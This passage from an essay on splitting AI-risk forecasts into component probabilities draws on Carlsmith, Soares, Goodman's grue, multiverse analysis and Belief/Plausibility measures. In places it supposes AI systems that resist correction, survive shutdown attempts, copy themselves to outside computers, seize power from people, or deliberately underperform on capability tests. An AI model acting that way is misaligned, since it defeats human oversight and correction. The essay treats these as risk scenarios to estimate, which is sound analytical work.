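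Reactions are harder to deal with. The forecaster can shorten the horizon, which gives companies less time to learn what regulators do and change their behaviour. The forecaster can also add the reaction as a component, by estimating what share of failures companies will hide at each response rate. Companies' behaviour after earlier increases in fines could serve as a precedent.

The forecaster could also use a historical record that already includes the reactions. For example, the share of dangerous products that regulators eventually corrected, after companies had tried to hide the danger, reflects many rounds of adjustment by both sides. That share may be a more reliable guide than a detailed model that omits some of the reactions. It applies to AI if the parties involved are much like the earlier ones. Companies and regulators may be, but an AI system that resists correction would be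 a new party.

### Who decides what has stayed the same

To transfer a precedent, a forecaster has to know which mechanisms have changed. Pearl and Bareinboim's method starts from a causal diagram on which the analyst marks every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. The analyst can then work out mathematically whether the old results can answer the new question, but has to choose the marks without help from the mathematics. A forecaster who sees AI as an ordinary technology will mark only the share of failures that are visible, and get 34%. One who expects AI systems to resist correction will also mark the response rates, and then can't get an estimate from the record. The two forecasters disagree about how AI will behave, which they hoped decomposing the question would help to settle.

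*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* describes a similar regress. It calls variables good if they fit a more detailed causal model that people already trust, but people need a reason to trust that model too. According to the post, the chain can end in something well established, such as physics, or in experiments. For example, researchers can rely on LDL and HDL if experiments that set their levels in different ways keep giving consistent results. A reader commented that the same difficulty affects any claim about what would happen if X were true, because X could be true in many ways. The reader knew of no principled way to weight them.

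Experiments can end the regress for cholesterol, because researchers can change people's diets and observe the effect on their hearts. Nobody can run repeated trials of advanced AI in different societies. The nearest substitute is to check whether a supposedly stable mechanism stayed stable through earlier changes. If the response rate for visible failures were close to 70% for cars, medicines and aircraft alike, that would be some reason to expect a similar rate for AI. If it ranged from 40% to 90%, the forecaster should use the whole range, which gives an overall response rate for AI of between 22% and 42%. But none of those technologies could resist correction, so this check can't detect a change caused by such resistance.

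The circularity is also a matter of degree, because people who disagree about AI as a whole may still agree about some of its mechanisms. Suppose the two forecasters both accept that 60% of serious AI failures will be hidden, and that regulators will respond to at most 10% of the hidden ones. Even if regulators responded to every visible failure, they would respond to at most 46% of serious failures overall (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10%). Both forecasters should therefore reject the historical figure of 64%, even if they disagree about whether AI systems will resist correction.

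## Splitting by similarity, measurability or purpose

Forecasters who can't agree on which causes AI will change may still have other reasons to prefer one decomposition. Carlsmith gives one in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, replying to Soares's accusation that he reached a low number by multiplying probabilities together. He says that every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that a good list of premises shows that amount and no more.

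### Finding the joints of an argument

Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. A forecaster should split this into separate events and estimate them more or less independently, because winning the lottery doesn't make a shark attack more likely. Carlsmith thinks some ordinary predictions are less obvious examples of the same thing, such as a very specific five-year forecast for a technology that the forecaster has no control over. A chief executive's plan for a company may contain as many steps, but they are more likely to succeed together because the executive chose steps that looked achievable and can push for each of them.

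To capture such connections in Silver's forecast about Trump, Carlsmith would add the premise that Trump is a really effective campaigner, while allowing that he could win the nomination even if he isn't. Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 had given that premise 20%, and put Trump's chances at 60% if it was true and 2% if it was false. Trump's overall chances would then be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 14%, which is within the range Silver later called appropriate. But Carlsmith picked this premise years after Trump had won. In 2015, a forecaster could just as sensibly have asked whether party leaders would unite to stop Trump, and might have reached a much lower number.

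Carlsmith and Soares both believe that the argument for AI risk has a natural structure, but they disagree about what it is. Carlsmith says that carving an argument "at the joints" takes "discriminating taste". Soares agrees that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive, but thinks Carlsmith was wrong to treat survival as disjunctive.

It is hard to say what would show that either Carlsmith or Soares had divided the argument in the right places. One could count a step as adding to an argument's conjunctiveness if it is still uncertain once all the earlier steps have happened. With Carlsmith's numbers, four of his six premises each cut the running probability by more than a third. With the numbers Soares gave for the same premises, two make no difference and none of the others cuts it by more than 15%. By this measure, the same list is highly conjunctive for Carlsmith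 and barely conjunctive for Soares. The measure only summarises the probabilities, so it can't help anyone check them.

Carlsmith's reply suggests another possible test, because he defends his premises as separate claims about which reasonable people can have largely uncorrelated uncertainties. The reviewers of his report don't fit that description well, since their six answers tended to rise and fall together. This is weak evidence against how he split the argument, because a reviewer's general attitude to AI could raise or lower all the answers under any split.

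The best evidence of taste would be a track record. If one person's decompositions kept producing more accurate forecasts than other people's on questions with known answers, it would be reasonable to trust that person's judgement even if they couldn't explain it, just as people trust experienced mechanics. But the track record would come from cases such as elections and product launches, and whether it applies to AI depends on how similar those cases are.

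### Two descriptions that fit the same record

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past cases can't settle such questions by themselves. In his "new riddle of induction", he invented the word "grue" for objects that are either green and examined before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. An emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if the green pattern continues, but blue if the grue pattern continues.

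Philosophers call a predicate (a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others) projectible if its past instances are good evidence about new ones. It is surprisingly hard to say why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. The date in the definition of "grue" does not by itself disqualify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that cosmologists make good use of "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which is also tied to a time. Moreover, people who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

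The entry compares the riddle to drawing a curve through points on a graph, where many curves fit any finite set of points. Suppose a type of machine causes one accident in its first year, two in its second and three in its third. The formula n, where n is the year, fits these figures and predicts four accidents in the fourth. The formula n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) fits them equally well and predicts ten.

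The components of an AI forecast raise the same problem. The forecaster who split the loss of control by the stages of a technology's life relied on a record in which institutions had corrected nineteen of twenty dangerous technologies. Those nineteen were "technologies that regulators eventually corrected", but they were also "technologies that could not plan against regulators". Two rules therefore fit the record equally well:

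- Regulators eventually correct about 95% of dangerous technologies.
- Regulators eventually correct about 95% of dangerous technologies that cannot plan against them, and few of those that can.

The first rule predicts that regulators will probably correct an AI system that can plan against them, and the second predicts that they probably won't. A more cautious forecaster could keep only the first half of the second rule, which makes no prediction about such a system.

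The second rule is easier to defend than "grue". Nobody knows of any way that the date an emerald is examined could affect its colour, but it is easy to see how planning could help a system avoid correction. Still, a forecaster who dislikes a precedent can always find some feature that the past cases share and AI lacks, such as having been invented before 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a person willing to project any concept can confirm almost anything by choosing strange enough ones. A forecaster who sets a precedent aside therefore needs a reason to think that the missing feature affects the outcome, and giving one usually requires an argument about causes.

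Past cases may also vary more than the wording of a component suggests. A technology such as the car can't plan against regulators, but its manufacturer can. Suppose manufacturers cooperated in twelve of the twenty cases, and regulators corrected all twelve technologies, while in the other eight the manufacturers hid the danger or fought the regulators, who corrected seven. The correction rate would drop from 100% to 88% when someone planned against the regulators, which is some evidence that opposition matters but doesn't usually succeed. However, eight cases are very few, and regulators can inspect and fine a company but may not be able to do the same to an AI system that plans better than they do.

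### Familiar words and natural kinds

Goodman's answer to the riddle was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is better entrenched and they should project it. In his view, "green" is the right category because it is entrenched, not the other way around. Projecting entrenched categories is sensible for most forecasts. An insurer who sorts customers into smokers and non-smokers is using categories that have worked well for decades, and has no reason to split smokers further by the weekday they were born.

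Goodman's advice is less helpful for a new technology. "Product", "regulator" and "recall" have long been used in prediction, while Carlsmith's "APS system" is recent. Following the advice would therefore mean preferring the list based on the stages of a technology's life to the list based on features of the AI system, whatever AI turned out to be like. Goodman did allow a new term to gain standing from a broader, familiar one. But "an AI system that plans against regulators" could gain it from "technology" or from "opponent who plans", a category that includes smugglers and tax evaders and has a different record.

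People who are worried about AI don't agree on a vocabulary. Soares chose not to use the term "APS system" in his comments, and thought this might explain some of his disagreement with Carlsmith. He has in mind AI systems that can reason deeply enough to produce things like lethal nanotechnology, whether or not they understand what power over people would let them do. He excludes systems that are more an extension of a human will than an alien mind, such as a computer simulation of a person's brain. Carlsmith didn't want to build that exclusion into the category, because he wanted to leave open whether such systems would do what people intend once they existed. Excluding them by definition could settle part of the question before anyone had estimated a component. Carlsmith also gives some probability to the possibility that thinking of AI systems as rational agents is misguided altogether.

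Other philosophers have looked for something in the world that makes "green" better than "grue". W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that green emeralds belong to a natural kind, a group whose members really are alike, and that grue emeralds don't. People are born with a sense of similarity that works fairly well, because creatures that generalised badly tended to die before they could reproduce. Science then improves on it. For example, biologists class the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, even though it looks like an ordinary mouse. Neither innate similarity nor science helps much with advanced AI, because our ancestors never had to deal with it and there is no mature science yet to establish whether it is more like a tool or a rival species.

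David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are simply more natural than others. In his account, the most natural properties are those a finished physics would list, and a property is less natural the longer its definition in those terms. Rice objects that nobody has a finished physics, so scientists would have to rely on philosophers' intuitions about what is natural. They would also have to reduce the properties used in sciences like biology to those of physics. A forecaster can't define "regulator" or "opponent" in terms of particles, and so can't compare the lengths of the two definitions.

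Physicists may sometimes identify good categories without a final theory. Rice discusses an argument by the philosopher Robert Batterman about many-particle systems, such as fluids. A theorem shows that such a system returns to equilibrium in the same way whether the disturbance came from inside or outside. Batterman infers that the medium-scale structures involved are real features of the world, and that physicists are right to use them to describe the system. Rice accepts that this can work in physics but notes that many sciences have no comparable theorem. The study of how institutions respond to AI doesn't have one either.

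The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes a more practical route, in which scientists keep revising their categories until the members share properties that support predictions and explanations. Doctors once treated fever as a disease, and later came to see it as a symptom of many diseases that need different treatments. Forecasters could likewise revise their categories of AI system when they notice that systems they had grouped together behave differently. But this takes many cases, including some in which the old category fails. There may be enough minor AI failures to learn from, but forecasters can't wait for a series of catastrophes before revising their categories.

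### Choosing what somebody can measure

A more modest rule is to choose components that somebody can measure or estimate. Rice thinks scientists mostly choose variables this way, and that they should. Whatever a model is for, its makers have to build it from the data and techniques they have, which Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". He recommends variables that existing techniques can handle, preferably techniques that have worked on similar problems. The variables should also be easy to connect to models of other parts of the system, easy to compare with available data, and save computing time.

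Rice's main example is a model of how chronic wasting disease spreads among mule deer. The deer move slowly through land with plenty of food and quickly through land without it, so the modellers could not treat the whole region as uniform. They divided it into squares 30 kilometres across, because that was the scale of the available measurements, and ignored differences between the seasons and the sexes. Simulating one year then took under four seconds instead of 45 hours, with similar results. Rice warns against inferring that the variables in a successful model are natural kinds, since they may only be the best the modellers could get.

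Murray and colleagues give more specific rules for how finely to split a risk. They keep splitting until an expert can estimate each component and the model includes every way AI could make a difference. For example, they separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might tempt more people to attack and might help each attacker work faster.

They leave out steps that an attack can succeed without, and steps that could fail only for a reason they have already counted. This helps prevent people from padding the list to reach a low total. They also avoid steps whose outcome would change which path the attacker takes. They don't split a component if choosing the sub-components would introduce more error than an expert's overall judgement, which usually happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers manage it.

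To test whether experts could judge such components, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with their justifications. The expert objected to all three. Only one expert was tested, but the same result is hard to imagine for Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of building safe systems. The reviewers in the earlier table gave that premise anything from 0.1% to 75%, so a false figure would not have stood out.

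### Whether this favours the familiar

This rule selects components because they have precedents, which may make the forecast seem more firmly based on history than it is. Murray and colleagues' rules can also conflict over whether to split a component. Suppose attackers have broken into 20% of the companies they targeted, but nobody recorded how. That is a reason to estimate the chance of a break-in as a single component, since the data don't distinguish between methods. But AI might make deceptive emails far more convincing without improving any other method, which is a reason to estimate each method separately.

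Suppose that deceiving an employee works 15% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 6% of the time, independently. Together they give the recorded 20%. If AI raises the success rate of deception to 40%, the total rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.94, or 44%. An expert who started from 20% and added a little for AI would probably have estimated much less. But without records of the method used, the 15% and the 6% are guesses, so the forecaster can show the effect of AI only by replacing a measured component with unmeasured ones.

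A component can be measurable without having precedents. Tests of AI systems, for example, measure abilities that no earlier technology had. Murray and colleagues bring these measurements into their model by asking experts how likely a step in an attack would be to succeed if a particular test task were the hardest that the attacker's AI could reliably complete. The measurements might all be too low, however, if testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities or the system deliberately does badly. Their model assumes that the test results are accurate, but they expect that a model that included the possibility of such errors would be more sensitive to it than to any other component.

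The bias is more serious for the parts of a risk that nobody can measure. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline like the record of cyberattacks made without AI. They also found that scenarios had to be very detailed before anyone could credibly estimate them, so they gave up some breadth and did not estimate the total risk.

Suppose a forecaster's measurable scenarios add up to a 2% risk, plus or minus half a percentage point, and the remaining scenarios could add between 0% and 10%, with a best guess of 5%. If the scenarios exclude each other, the best estimate of the total is 7%, with a wide range. A forecaster who reports only the measurable part will give a more precise estimate, 2%, but it will leave out the remaining scenarios. The difficulty of measuring those scenarios is not evidence that their risk is small. Rice allows exceptions to his rules, since scientists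 facing a new kind of phenomenon may do best to build a new kind of model. Loss of control to AI seems a good candidate for such an exception.

### Different components for different users

Perhaps the best decomposition depends on its purpose. Woodward defends his criteria for variables as means to one end, explaining causes, and Rice agrees that people should judge a model partly by whether it suits its purpose. A regulator, an insurer and an AI laboratory might all worry about the same kind of cyberattack but have different decisions to make.

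| User | Decision | Useful components |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Which rules to impose | The risk with and without each rule |
| Insurer | What to charge | The chance and size of a claim, and the chance that many customers claim at once |
| Laboratory | Where to add safeguards | The steps of an attack that its system makes easier |

Murray and colleagues mention three uses for their models: deciding which defences to pay for, deciding which tests to run, and setting limits on acceptable risk. They estimate the probability that each step succeeds, but they also describe a method by Rodriguez and colleagues that identifies the steps that use at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measures how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. That method might suit a company deciding which step to make harder, but a regulator needs probabilities to set a limit like the one in American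 aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Purpose can also help with social components, to which Woodward's criteria are hard to apply. Many concepts in the social sciences cover a cluster of features, none of which is required in every case. Suppose an AI company counts as having a good safety culture if it has any three of six features, such as protection for whistleblowers, independent audits and a large safety team. Two companies could both qualify without sharing any of the six. It is then unclear what intervening on "safety culture" would mean or what effect it would have, but forecasters still can't ignore how companies behave. They can instead choose a measure that suits their purpose. An insurer might use the number of incidents each company reports, and a regulator might use whether it follows its published safety rules. Both measures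 are clear enough to work with, but the insurer and the regulator are no longer estimating the same thing.

A drawback of the purpose-relative view is that a decomposition can be useful to someone and still give the wrong total. Suppose a government uses a laboratory's estimate of 1% to decide whether to license an AI system, and an insurer's estimate of 10% to decide how much to set aside for victims. Each decomposition may have served the organisation that made it, but if both estimates are for the same event over the same period, at least one is wrong, and the government can't justify using both by saying that it had two purposes.

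People with different purposes can agree on a probability and still have reason to act differently. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and would prevent an accident that does $10 billion of damage. If only money matters, a regulator that counts all the damage would want the safeguard when the accident's probability is above 2%, since 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. A company that would pay only $1 billion of the damage would want it only above 20%. If both put the probability at 5%, only the regulator would want the safeguard.

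Purpose can't settle the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares either, because both were trying to find out how likely a catastrophe is. In his replies, Carlsmith also sketches a much shorter argument that depends on two probabilities, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right to expect disaster if it does. This might suit a busy reader who is better at judging people than technical arguments, though it wouldn't help an engineer decide what to fix.

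Suppose such a reader gives AGI a 65% chance and Yudkowsky's group a 25% chance of being right, and puts the risk from AGI at 90% if they are right and 2% if they are wrong. The total risk is 0.65 × (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 2%), or about 16%. If the reader also accepts Carlsmith's 5% and believes his premises cover nearly all of the risk, at least one of these numbers has to change, and knowing the forecast's purpose doesn't show which.

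## Checks that expose the effect of a decomposition

The reader who got 16% from one argument and accepted 5% from another knows that at least one estimate has to change, but not which decomposition is better. Forecasters can deliberately look for such conflicts, even when they disagree about how to split a question.

### Splitting a component again

In a refinement test, a forecaster splits one component into steps that are together equivalent to it, estimates each step, and compares their product with the original estimate. If the probabilities are coherent, the two figures match. Soares sets a demanding standard of this kind in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks the probabilities of later stages, once forecasters have taken the earlier ones into account, should be so high that adding more steps could not lower the total.

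Carlsmith gave 40% to his fifth premise, that the damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A forecaster who agrees with that figure might split the premise into three steps: the AI systems survive the first attempts to shut them down, they gain more power than people can take back by force, and people never recover it by other means. Three equal probabilities would each have to be about 74% to give 40%. If the forecaster instead writes 60%, 70% and 70%, the product is 29%, and Carlsmith's total falls from 5.1% to 3.8%.

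The forecaster should also split the premise the other way, into routes. Suppose they sort the ways of losing power by main cause (cyberattacks, weapons or economic dependence) and give these 25%, 20% and 15%. The premise then has a probability of 60%, and the overall forecast is 7.7%. The same person's estimate of the same premise therefore ranges from 29% to 60%, depending on how they split it. Using only the first split would have suggested that 40% was too high, even though the second suggests it was too low.

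If the split was exact, a change in the total means that some number is wrong. But suppose one of the steps had been "the AI systems copy themselves to computers outside the company". People could lose power without that happening, so the product should be lower than the original figure even if every number is right.

A forecaster can also pass this test easily with poor estimates. As with Carlsmith's four versions, they can match the numbers from memory. It is better to use separate groups of people, provided the groups are large enough for ordinary differences of opinion to average out. Someone who gives every step 100% will pass however wrong they are. Soares's quick answers failed the test because his total fell from 77% to 69% when he went from three premises to six.

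### Arguing for both outcomes

Soares also suggests writing a conjunctive case for catastrophe and another for survival, and comparing the two. If the conditions listed in each case are enough for its outcome, the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the probability of that outcome, so the two products can't add up to more than 100%. If the conditions are only necessary, each product is a maximum, so the two can't add up to less than 100%.

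The probabilities of suffering a catastrophe and avoiding it must add up to 100%. Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's illustration add up to 27.5%, so they can't both be complete totals, but the sum doesn't show which list of conditions is wrong.

Comparing the lists condition by condition helps show where they conflict. Read literally, Soares's three conditions limit the chance of survival to 22.5%. But Carlsmith's first premise leaves a 35% chance that nobody can build the dangerous systems by 2070, in which case humanity avoids this particular catastrophe. A forecaster who wants to use both lists has to raise the probability of Carlsmith's first premise to at least 77.5%, raise Soares's figures, or stop claiming that survival needs all three conditions.

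The last repair looks the most sensible, because the difficulty of the technical problem hardly matters if nobody builds the systems. The forecaster can then limit both questions to worlds where people can build them. By Carlsmith's numbers, the chance of catastrophe in those worlds is about 8%, so a conjunctive case for survival would have to account for the other 92%.

Carlsmith found it unclear what it would mean to assign a probability to "survival needs all three", and he dislikes assigning probabilities to his own probabilities. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the earlier formula's s, the chance of survival if at least one condition fails, because that estimate is about the world rather than about their own probabilities.

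This check is weak because forecasters choose how to reconcile the two lists. Someone attached to 5% can adjust the survival list until it gives 95%, as Carlsmith's positive wording did. If forecasters publish the first and last versions of each list, readers can at least see which numbers changed. The lists can also agree perfectly and still be wrong if both leave out the same possibility.

### Running every reasonable version

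Scientists face a similar problem when they can prepare the same data for analysis in several reasonable ways. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes trying all of them. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice in preparing the data, repeats the analysis for every consistent combination of options, and reports all the results.

They tested the idea on a published finding that fertility affects how religious women say they are, and that the effect differs between single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether someone "dating or involved with only one partner" was single. Five such choices gave 180 combinations for the first study, but 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120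 gave a statistically significant result, including the one the original researchers had reported.

In a second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result, and the results depended a lot on how the researchers classified the women who chose that ambiguous answer about dating. Besides casting doubt on the finding, the method showed what to fix. Steegen and colleagues calculate that a clearer question about relationships would have cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40.

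Specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described in 2020, is a similar check. The analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which choices produced each one, so readers can see whether, say, all the high results share one choice.

For an AI forecast, the choices would include how many steps to split a component into and which precedents to use. In an invented example, the outcome requires that people build dangerous systems and that institutions fail to correct them. The forecaster estimates the first component at 25% using a long list of steps and 40% using a short one, and can defend three different historical failure rates for the second.

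| Dangerous systems | Institutions fail 5% of the time | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list: 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Short list: 40% | 2% | 8% | 20% |

The forecaster could also add two percentage points for routes outside the list, which makes twelve versions. Their totals range from 1.25% to 22%, with a median of 7.5%. Moving from the lowest failure rate to the highest multiplies the totals in the table by ten, while moving from the long list to the short one multiplies them by only 1.6. More work on the precedents would therefore help most. The 25% and the 40% are one person's answers to the same question, so at least one is wrong and should be corrected, whereas the three failure rates reflect real uncertainty about which past cases resemble AI.

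The forecaster also chooses which versions to include. If they find two more defensible precedents, with failure rates of 4% and 6%, there are twenty versions and the median forecast halves to 3.8%, because the new precedents happen to resemble one already on the list. The range barely changes, now running from 1% to 22%.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) describes the temptation to treat the most frequent results as the most likely, which other researchers have called an "illusion of probability". The proposed alternative is to treat every result that occurs as possible. This only makes sense if every version is justified, and a forecaster who follows it must take the 22% as seriously as the 7%.

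People can also disagree about which versions to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe two researchers who ran a specification curve on three data sets and concluded that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Another team doubted some of their choices, ran its own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Steegen and colleagues accept that listing the options is subjective, but consider it much less misleading than reporting a single result.

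Part of that disagreement came from looking at a narrower group and activity. Similarly, a set of AI forecasts that mixes deadlines of 2043 and 2070, or extinction and loss of power, will vary for reasons unrelated to decomposition. Forecasters should fix the event and the date before they vary anything else.

Gelman, who co-wrote both papers, sees the multiverse mainly as a tool for criticism, which seems the right use for it here too. A wide spread of results is good evidence that a single published number depended on unreported choices, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence of accuracy, since the same person may have written every version with the same answer in mind.

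### Routes that bypass the list

All the versions may also omit the same route to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deal with this by adding a term. They count three permanent outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that people can't reverse, and the loss of any meaningful human influence over the long-term future. If E is any of these, and C is a specified catastrophe involving AI, then

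P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C)

This is the law of total probability again. The last term covers futures such as one where institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until people can't take them back, with no disaster along the way. Leaving out the term means assuming it is zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities, but an invented example shows how much omitting the gradual route could matter. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and then a 30% chance of becoming permanent, it contributes 3 percentage points of risk. If the gradual route adds another 2 points, the total is 5%, and a forecaster who left that route out would miss two-fifths of the risk. Carlsmith's list omits a gradual loss of power that never causes a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks such cases are rare, and if he gave them a probability, readers could see how rare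 he thinks they are.

The equation also prevents people who compare forecasts before and after a safeguard from concluding that it made things worse just because a conditional probability rose. Suppose a catastrophe occurs in ten of 100 possible futures, and the harm is permanent in three of those ten. A safeguard prevents five of the seven recoverable catastrophes and one of the three permanent ones, leaving four catastrophes, two of them permanent. The conditional probability that a catastrophe is permanent rises from 30% to 50%, even though the overall risk of permanent harm falls from 3% to 2%.

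Adding an extra term does not help anyone find what belongs in it, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will make it too small. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend searching for routes in two directions. The assessor uses an event tree to work forward from something the AI system can do to what could follow, and a fault tree to work back from a harm to what would make it possible. For example, the assessor might work back from the mass manipulation of a society to advanced psychological modelling, and from there to strong reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour. If one search finds a route that the other missed, the forecaster knows that at least one tree was incomplete.

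Additional prompts widen the search. Assessors imagine one ability at its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, then do the same for the next ability. They also consider harm from a system that does something dangerous very well, from one that does something useful badly, and from combinations of the two. For example, a system might plan very well but misunderstand the side effects of its plans.

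The result is a longer list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a severity, but assessors can't read a total risk directly from it. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding them up, to keep the worst dangers visible. Ten mutually exclusive scenarios with a 1% chance each would add up to a 10% risk, but the highest single figure would be 1%. The method also takes considerable time and expertise. Assessors may fixate on the examples they are given, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method fully deals with dangers nobody has thought of.

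### When a premise comes true

Some components resolve long before the outcome does, which gives forecasters another check. If Carlsmith's first premise is true, his other numbers imply a risk of 5.1% divided by 0.65, or about 8%. If the second premise is also true, they imply about 10%.

The evidence available by late 2026 makes the first premise, that people can affordably build APS systems, far more likely than 65%. Wisakanto and colleagues already cited computer-using agents from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Sienicki and Sienicki consider it demonstrated that AI can help with AI research in specific settings. The premise now looks nearly certain if a system only has to outperform the best humans at one or two important tasks.

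A stricter reader could still call Carlsmith's premise open, because it is hard to tell from the outside how well a system understands power, and "some tasks" in his definition could mean one kind of research or a combination of research, strategy and persuasion. Soares also has a different kind of system in mind, so evidence that settles Carlsmith's premise might not settle a version written by Soares.

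The second premise is easier to judge. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because collections of specialised tools might remove the need for planning agents, but large companies are building general-purpose agents. This is good evidence that the incentives are strong, although they could weaken if such agents began to cause serious harm. A forecaster who gives both premises 95% and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets an overall risk of 8.9%.

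It is less obvious whether the other numbers should stay the same. They are conditional on the first two premises, so learning only that those premises are true is no reason to change the numbers. But in practice people also learn when the systems arrived, who built them and how they behave. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, so the date alone should affect his later estimates.

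Suppose a forecaster thought in 2021 that, if the systems arrived by 2070, there was a one-in-four chance they would arrive early. The forecaster gave the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, a probability of 60% if the systems arrived early and about 33% if they arrived late. The weighted average is 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figure. Once the systems have arrived early, the forecaster should use 60% for this premise. With the first two premises true, the total probability is then about 15% instead of 10%.

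Other evidence could lower the total. Carlsmith expects developers to release systems in limited ways, learn what goes wrong and withdraw them if necessary. If this had worked better than expected, a forecaster might cut the probability of the third premise to 25%, which would lower the total to about 6%. A forecaster who divided 5.1% by the probabilities of the settled premises without revising the others would repeat part of Silver's mistake about Trump.

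This check can also reveal changes that a forecaster has not explained. Carlsmith reported in May 2022 that his estimate had risen above 10%. Setting his first two premises to 100% would have raised the 2021 product only to 9.9%, so he must have raised a later premise or given more weight to routes to catastrophe that his premises don't cover.

The most informative premises resolve last. Nobody can confirm the fourth premise, about damage from power-seeking systems, until AI has done a trillion dollars of damage.

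### Separating ignorance from evidence

In all these calculations, a 40% estimate based on extensive evidence looks the same as a 40% estimate from a forecaster who has no idea. Ranges can show the difference. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts for a best guess and a range for each component of one attack scenario. They then repeatedly drew random values from distributions fitted to the answers to see how widely the total damage could vary. They still advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

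*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that such distributions impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that forecasters can rarely justify. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends measures that separate ignorance from randomness, such as Belief and Plausibility. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

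An expert on AI risk would divide a total of 1 among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share assigned to evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility is that share plus the share assigned to ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn's method divides the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. The table shows some of Lohn's examples.

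| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The first two experts would both say 25%, but only the first claims to know much. The last two rows could describe the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 study of disagreement about AI. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet they have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants these questions, so the example shows only what they could have thought. Lohn suspects that the groups' Beliefs did differ, because the groups drew on different historical patterns.

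These measures may also reduce partition dependence. A forecaster who knows nothing about three listed types of catastrophe can assign the whole amount to ignorance. If they could enter only probabilities, they would be more likely to give each type a share.

Combining several experts' answers reintroduces hidden choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts contradict each other in 29% of the combined weight. Dempster's rule discards that part and scales up the remainder, which gives a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. A third method suits experts who have read the same evidence.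 Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some give paradoxical results.

Belief and Plausibility are also harder to act on than a probability. The earlier $200 million safeguard was worth buying if the accident's probability was above 2%, but for the expert in the second row, Belief is far below 2% and Plausibility is far above it. Lohn explains how to report and combine these numbers but gives no rule for choosing an action. A government that acted on Plausibility would pay for protection against almost anything poorly understood, while one that acted on Belief would ignore new dangers until evidence of them had built up.

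The probability of 25% gives an answer, but it is very sensitive to small changes in the expert's estimates. If the expert moved just 0.001 from ignorance to evidence for the catastrophe, the probability would rise to 40%. Experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief, and Lohn accepts that this could make the newer measures less accurate.

Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Forecasters could ask the same about each component. Two people might both give Carlsmith's third premise 40%, but one assigns 0.4 to evidence for it, 0.6 to evidence against it and 0 to the unknown, while the other assigns 0.04, 0.06 and 0.9. New research should move the second person's estimate much more, so that estimate is also a better candidate for splitting further.
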